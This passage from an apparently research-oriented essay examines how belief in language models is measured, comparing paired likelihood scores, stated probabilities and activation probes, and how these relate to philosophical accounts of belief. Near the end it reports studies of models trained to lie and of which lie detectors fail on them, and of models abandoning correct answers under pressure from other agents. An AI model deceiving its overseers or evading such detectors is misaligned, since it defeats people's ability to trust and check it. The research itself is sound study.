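Estimating the belief from the stated probability alone kept over 90% of the predictive performance above chance for the best models, but far less for weak ones. For example, suppose that chance is 50%, all the other responses together give 90% correct orderings, and the stated probability gives 87%. The stated probability then recovers 37 of the 40 points above chance, or 92.5%.

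Weak models also responded differently to equivalent questions. A bet that wins 2 points or loses 1 is worth taking if the chance of winning is above one third. Many models needed a higher probability to take such a bet than to make the same decision when the prompt gave them the one-third threshold. These differences were largely absent in the strongest models.

The 2023 and 2026 studies asked different questions about very different models, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Hu and Levy mostly checked whether answers were correct. Smolin and Wilder checked whether a stated probability predicts the model's other responses, which it can do even when the probability and the responses are all wrong. They also didn't compare stated probabilities with the likelihoods of completions, so their result doesn't show that asking the model is better than scoring pairs. Gekhman and colleagues'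 results fit the pattern for weaker models. When they asked their 7-to-9-billion-parameter models to write a numerical rating for each answer, the ratings worked poorly, and the probability of "True" worked much better.

### Chat-tuned models and written reasoning

Chat tuning changes where an answer appears. A chatbot may begin with "The capital of Australia is" before it names a city. Both "Canberra" and "Sydney" may then be very unlikely directly after the question, so the score compares two texts that the model would rarely write. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) deals with such failures and cites Xinpeng Wang and colleagues (2024), who found that first-token probabilities do not match the text answers of instruction-tuned models.

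The gap between results from generation and likelihood scoring varies from model to model. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), it was 56 points in a test of a Qwen model, 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 points for Mistral-7B. The 56-point gap came from a chat template that didn't fit the position at which the researchers scored the answer. Three compatible set-ups differed by only 2 points. Researchers therefore need to check likelihood scoring separately on each model.

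Written answers have format problems too. In tests by Villuri and colleagues, Qwen3-8B scored 94.3% when it had to choose between "YES" and "NO", but only 84.8% when it could write freely, because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither word. Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" nearly every time even before chat tuning, so chat tuning is not always the cause of a poor answer.

Models that reason in writing raise a deeper problem, because the answer may depend on text that doesn't exist yet when the researcher scores the pair. If $r$ is a reasoning text that the model might write after the prompt $x$, the probability that it ends with the answer $y$ is

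$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r).$$

When a model reasons before answering, the probability of an answer is its average probability across every possible reasoning text, weighted by how likely the model is to write each one. A paired test that puts the answer directly after the prompt measures the probability without any reasoning, which can be very different.

When Villuri and colleagues let Qwen3-0.6B write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before answering the logic questions, its accuracy rose from 50.0% to 90.2%. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy only to 81.0%, so reasoning did more than correct the model's tendency to say "YES". But a probe on the activations from before any reasoning was already right 89.8% of the time. We can't tell from these figures whether the model used its reasoning to work out something new or to express what it had already computed.

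A stated probability can also depend on the reasoning the model writes before giving it. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per area, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A single stated probability may therefore reflect one line of reasoning more than a stable view of the case.

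The same applies to paired scores after reasoning, so a researcher should sample several reasoning texts, score the pair after each, and average the probabilities before taking logarithms. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.9 after two texts and 0.0001 after a third, with the incorrect answer taking the rest each time. The average probability of the correct answer is 0.60. But the three paired loss differences are +2.2, +2.2 and −9.2 nats, and their average of −1.6 wrongly suggests that the model usually favours the incorrect answer. If the reasoning already states the answer, scoring the pair adds little, and counting how often each answer appears is simpler.

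Researchers must also choose when to apply a probe. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes earlier probes that read a model's activations just after the question. They could predict the model's success on trivia better than chance, but success on mathematics was harder to predict. The paper therefore probes the activations while the model is writing its reasoning.

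### Which measure to use

Likelihood comparisons are usually the best choice for small models that cannot follow instructions and for models without chat tuning. They also suit grammar, where both sentences in a good pair have the same meaning. In arithmetic, high pair accuracy shows only that a model can tell certain right solutions from certain wrong ones. Testing whether it can solve the problem requires having it write its own solutions, preferably with both greedy decoding and sampling, since greedy decoding can hide probability that the model spreads over many wrong answers.

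Written answers are also the right measure of what users will read. They should be generated with the same chat template and amount of reasoning that users will get. For an uncertain event, such as whether a patient has a disease, a capable model's stated probability is more informative than its likelihoods for two sentences, but it should be averaged over several reasoning texts. Comparing the stated probability with a few of the model's decisions would show whether the model acts on it. For weaker models, the probability the model assigns to "True" after a proposed answer is a better measure than a written number.

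Probes are worth the extra work when researchers suspect that a model encodes information that its outputs don't show. They require access to activations and labelled examples, and they should outperform three simpler predictors: the visible text, the output probabilities with a fitted cut-off, and a probe on another model.

Access to a model's probabilities sometimes determines which method researchers can use. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of higher mathematics, ranked the answer options by likelihood for models with public parameters but used written answers for closed models, whose probabilities were not available. A difference between the two groups could therefore come partly from the method. Testing the open models both ways would show how much the method contributes.

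## Whether preferring a sentence amounts to believing it

The measures in the previous section often disagree, and deciding which one measures belief requires some idea of what a belief is. The best case for the paired score comes from dispositionalism, the philosophical view that a belief is a tendency to behave in certain ways. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on whether AI systems can have beliefs and desires, cites the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, in which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. For example, someone who wants milk and believes the shop is open will walk to the shop.

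A language model does little besides continue text, and its probabilities are its tendencies to continue text in particular ways. The paired loss difference measures one of these tendencies exactly. If a model keeps giving Canberra a higher probability than Sydney when researchers reword the question or add irrelevant sentences, it has a stable tendency to answer Canberra rather than Sydney. Dispositionalists would consider that tendency a good part of believing the answer.

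A related view, interpretationism, holds that a system has beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs. Smolin and Wilder built their test on this view. Adding a second hidden number for each case did not detectably improve their predictions, and for the most capable models the predictions also held for subjects and kinds of instruction left out of the fitting. This is good evidence that belief is a useful concept for such models. But Smolin and Wilder infer a belief from many responses and do not identify it with any one of them, whereas a paired score is a single kind of response.

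Stalnaker's definition also mentions desires, which makes it harder to infer belief from the paired score. If a model trained only on text can be said to want anything, it wants to predict text. Favouring "Canberra" would serve that desire equally well whether the model believed that Canberra is Australia's capital or only that people usually write "Canberra" at this point.

### What a good predictor does with a falsehood

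In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) discuss a well-known form of this objection by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan. He argues that a basic language model only models which words are likely to follow others, so its internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to whether those words are true.

Some prompts separate predicting text from stating facts. The table gives invented probabilities for one model.

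| Prompt | Canberra | Sydney | Paired loss difference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.41 |
| Many tourists wrongly think that the capital of Australia is | 0.04 | 0.60 | −2.71 |
| In her novel, parliament has moved to Sydney, and the capital of Australia is | 0.05 | 0.50 | −2.30 |

A good predictor should favour Sydney after the second and third prompts, and so would a person asked to finish the sentences. This preference wouldn't show that the model's beliefs about Australia had changed between rows.

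The first prompt also has an imagined writer, who could be a geographer, a schoolchild or someone setting a quiz. This is a problem even if, as a defender of the score can argue, only the first prompt counts because only its completion asserts anything. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a model can base its response on anything the prompt includes or leaves out. Clever prompting therefore cannot reveal what the model really thinks independently of the text.

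Measurements inside the model can have the same problem. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists. They tested eight existing probes for detecting falsehoods, and many failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers followed the same character description.

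But the tourist example also counts against Shanahan. A model that has learned the right answer can use the word "wrongly" to rule out Canberra, so having learned the truth helps it predict a false completion. Levinstein and Herrmann make this reply more generally. An investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies, and a system trained only to predict text may likewise track the truth as a means to that end. Whether it does is an empirical question, because some environments give accurate beliefs little advantage. In Krestnikov's corpora with a dominant false rule, for example, favouring that rule lowered the loss.

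Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, raise a different objection, which applies even if a model represents the world internally. A belief is defective if it is false, but nothing is wrong with falsely imagining that one is a head chef. If a model is trained only to predict text, its internal states are not defective as long as they help it predict, even when they represent a simpler world than the real one. They conclude that such models generally have no beliefs. This could change if a model were trained further with rewards for truthful answers, connected to a camera, or trained on text chosen for its truth.

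The paired score works best on models without chat tuning, which, if they are right, are the least likely to have beliefs. But they assume that the purpose of training determines what a model's internal states are for. Evolution selected humans for reproduction rather than for truth, as Levinstein and Herrmann note, yet people still track the truth in many areas.

These objections show that preferring a sentence isn't enough to establish believing it, though they don't show that models lack beliefs. For most ordinary facts, people write the truth more often than any one falsehood, so a model that tracks the facts would score about the same as one that tracks what people write.

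### Definitions that claim no more than they measure

Researchers can avoid objections about text prediction by defining belief as the preference itself, as Churina and colleagues do, because this definition does not depend on why the model has the preference. But under this definition, "the model believes Canberra is the capital" implies nothing about what the model will write, infer or recommend.

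Churina and colleagues also describe beliefs as "internal factual representations", and their abstract concludes that misinformation replaces these representations. A reversed preference does not establish that they were replaced. Some of their other measurements suggest that part of the original knowledge survives. When they read off a prediction at each layer, the preference for false answers appeared mainly in layers 25 to 36, the last third of the model. They take this as a sign that training mostly disturbed a late stage of processing rather than overwriting everything uniformly. They also copied activations from the original model into the retrained one, which restored the correct preference in up to 56.8% of cases. In those cases, the later layers could still turn the original activations into the right answer.

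The claims in Krestnikov's November version stay closer to what he measured. He defines truth as correct mathematical derivations and accurate Wikipedia paragraphs, adds that "models compress text, not reality", and treats pair accuracy as a measure of how a model ranks completions. The title is an exception because it still calls truth a "compression artifact", although he no longer claims to have shown that compression causes the preference.

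Hofweber and colleagues offer a more careful operational definition, for the strength of a belief. They ask the model "Is it the case that $p$?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, $\mathrm{as}(p)$, and all the ways of disagreeing, $\mathrm{ds}(p)$. The strength of the belief is

$$\mathrm{cr}(p) = \frac{\mathrm{as}(p)}{\mathrm{as}(p) + \mathrm{ds}(p)}.$$

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.40, other forms of agreement 0.10, "no" 0.15, other forms of disagreement 0.05, and replies that avoid the question the remaining 0.30. Counting only "yes" would give a strength of 0.40, but the formula gives 0.50/0.70, or 0.71. Like the family share, the formula adds up alternative forms before comparing the two sides. It also compares a claim with its denial. A model that thinks Melbourne is Australia's capital should therefore answer "no" when asked whether Canberra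 is the capital, but comparing Canberra with Sydney would miss the mistake. Hofweber and colleagues call the result revealed belief and say it fails for models that can lie.

### Four standards for a belief

Representationalism is stricter than either definition. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) associates it with the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, who held that a mental state requires an internal representation with the right role in producing behaviour. A model could contain rich representations that do not play this role.

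Economists can learn what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a model cannot receive payment and may not care about money. Researchers can, however, inspect and alter every activation inside a model, so Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for belief representations there. They propose four standards, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The paired score measures output, so it can at most be evidence that a model contains a representation that meets these standards.

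| Standard | What it requires | Result for the paired score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mostly correct on facts the model should know | Passes on well-known facts |
| Coherence | Stable under rewording, and consistent across negations and combinations of claims | Fails on some rewordings; combinations untested |
| Uniformity | One way of representing truth across subjects | Untested |
| Use | The representation guides what the model outputs | Untested; a preference sometimes fails to guide writing |

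The score passes the test of accuracy because large models favour the true answer for most familiar facts. But many other properties coincide with truth on such facts, including being commonly believed and appearing in textbooks. This can easily mislead, as Levinstein and Herrmann showed with probes they trained on true and false statements. The probes classified scientific facts with 82.6% accuracy at the model's last layer, but accuracy fell to 40.8% on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original scientific facts and negated statements about companies to the training data raised this only to 52.6%. The probes had learned something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones.

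They also suggest testing probes on chance events, which would suit the paired score. If a prompt describes an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, the next ball drawn should be yellow with probability 0.6. The correct paired loss difference between "yellow" and "purple" is therefore log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 nats. There is no popular misconception about this urn, and the test checks the strength of the preference as well as its direction.

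Testing whether the score is coherent requires changing the prompt or the wording. After a single prompt, the difference between Canberra and Sydney plus the difference between Sydney and Melbourne always equals the difference between Canberra and Melbourne. All three differences are computed from the same three losses, so any set of probabilities would pass. When the prompt or wording changes, the score can fail, as it did for GPT-3 when "U.S. of A." replaced "USA".

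Researchers can apply the same formula to statements about cities and to sums even if the model processes the two in unrelated ways, so applying it to both does not establish uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some evidence against a single representation of truth. The activations that separate true from false statements about cities seem to differ even between affirmative and negated statements.

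They illustrate the use standard with a model that has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. Suppose researchers find the activations that mark "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true and shift them towards false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. The paired score cannot provide this evidence by itself, because researchers compute it from the output that the representation is supposed to explain. The score also may not match the model's other behaviour. In multi-step arithmetic, Krestnikov's models favoured correct solutions over incorrect ones but never wrote a correct solution themselves.

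### Neighbouring facts, new information and probability

Three studies from 2026 test standards of this kind. Each shows what a single preference can miss, although none scored pairs of completions.

In *Illusions of Confidence?* (January 2026), Xu, Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model that knows a fact also knows related facts. They collected 2,000 facts from science, the arts, social science and sport, each with about eight related questions. Their score multiplies the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for the related questions. A model that always answers the main question correctly but gets three related questions right 90%, 90% and 10% of the time scores 0.43.

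The next step was to put the model under pressure, for instance by showing it wrong answers from other agents. In a pilot study, pressure reduced Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 100% to 33.8% on 995 questions it had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. The main experiment also used only questions that a model had always answered correctly. After a single piece of misleading input from other agents, accuracy fell as follows.

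| Model | Drop for the 35% of facts with the most consistent neighbours | Drop for the 35% with the least consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0 points | 25.7 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6 points | 28.8 points |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 11.3 points | 22.6 points |
| OLMo2-32B | 18.7 points | 28.3 points |

The model had answered every question in these two groups correctly every time, so repeating the main question could not have separated them. Related questions did separate them, though the model often changed its answer even on the better-connected facts. A paired test could use the same design by scoring correct and incorrect completions about facts related to each one tested.

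In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (September 2026), Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad measured how well a model's beliefs survive new information. They imagine a model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is more fragile than its belief about Paris. They trained probes to classify statements as true, false or neither. They then paired each statement P that the model seemed to believe with every other statement x that it did not reject, in the form "Given x, P". A belief's stability is the share of these pairings in which its probability stays above a threshold.

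Dies and colleagues tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. In the median model, average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the medical uses of drugs. A statement's probability alone predicted less than half of the variation in its stability. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs shifted more than equally probable but more stable ones when a user repeatedly challenged them.

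That last result is the most persuasive, because it links the measure to behaviour outside the probe. The threshold is more doubtful, because it is the lowest probability of any statement the probe classifies as believed, and with three classes this can be little more than one third. A belief could therefore count as having survived even when the probe assigns more probability to its being false or undecided than to its being true.

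The third study, *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026), from the end of September, tested whether probabilities for related claims were consistent. It used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, only one of which could apply. Li, He and Li asked whether each label applied and, separately, whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of questions. The two probabilities of "yes" in each pair should add up to 1. If a model gives 0.4 to "the label is X" and 0.3 to "the label is not X", the sum is 0.3 too low.

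Qwen3.8-27B had almost the same average error, 0.293, when Li and colleagues used the probability of the first token of its answer. In 196 of the 480 pairs, it rejected both a statement and its negation. When the model stated its probabilities in writing, the average error was 0.122. Jev, a commercial system that returns probabilities instead of text, had an error of 0.064, about five times as much as random variation between repeated calls would explain. Jev gave the three labels a combined probability of 1.14.

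The questions were about texts in the prompt, so these errors may not occur with facts learned in training. But the first-token method resembles a paired comparison of "yes" with "no", and a test with only one question from each pair would have missed the contradiction. Factual pairs need the same check, with one prompt for the capital and another for a city that is not the capital.

### Truthfulness and common misconceptions

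Even a model whose beliefs met all these standards could say something false, because truthfulness depends on what the model asserts. TruthfulQA tests truthfulness when the model writes its answers, but the benchmark's MC1 and MC2 scores, which are based on likelihoods, do not.

Both scores fail on common misconceptions, as they do on the myth about the brain, because people repeat these misconceptions in stock phrases. When asked what happens if you break a mirror, people who believe the superstition say "seven years of bad luck", while people who know better have no fixed way of saying that nothing happens.

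In 2021, Lin and colleagues found that the best model's written answers were truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for people, and that the largest models were generally the least truthful. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on DeepMind's Gopher model, notes that Lin and colleagues had collected the questions adversarially against the largest GPT-3, so low scores for that model were to be expected. The decline with size also appeared in other model families. All of these models are now long out of date, and newer ones may have seen the questions in training.

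MC1 scores are not always comparable either. The Gopher team listed the answer options in the prompt, which lets a model compare them, whereas *LoFiT* (2024) describes scoring each answer separately as a continuation of the question.

A model can favor the correct completion in a paired test and still give the incorrect one as its answer. Xu and colleagues asked a model who was the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. It answered "Marcelo Viana" every time, so it would almost certainly pass a paired test against another mathematician, Jacob Palis. But when other agents agreed on Palis, it gave that incorrect answer instead. Its belief may have changed, or it may only have gone along with the group.

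Deliberate falsehoods are harder still to detect from probabilities. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they believe and checked those beliefs in their written reasoning. When models were prompted to lie, a detector based on log-probabilities had worked better on more capable models, but it did much worse on the 13 trained models, as did detectors based on activations. Only a judge that read the models' reasoning still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Part of its advantage came from selecting models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning.

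The reverse can happen when a question has many true answers. Suppose that, for the question about the broken mirror, a model gives "seven years of bad luck" a probability of 0.20 and divides 0.70 equally among ten true answers, such as "nothing" and "you have to sweep up the glass". Each true answer has a probability of 0.07, so the model fails every pair by 1.05 nats. Yet seven in ten answers sampled from these probabilities will be true.
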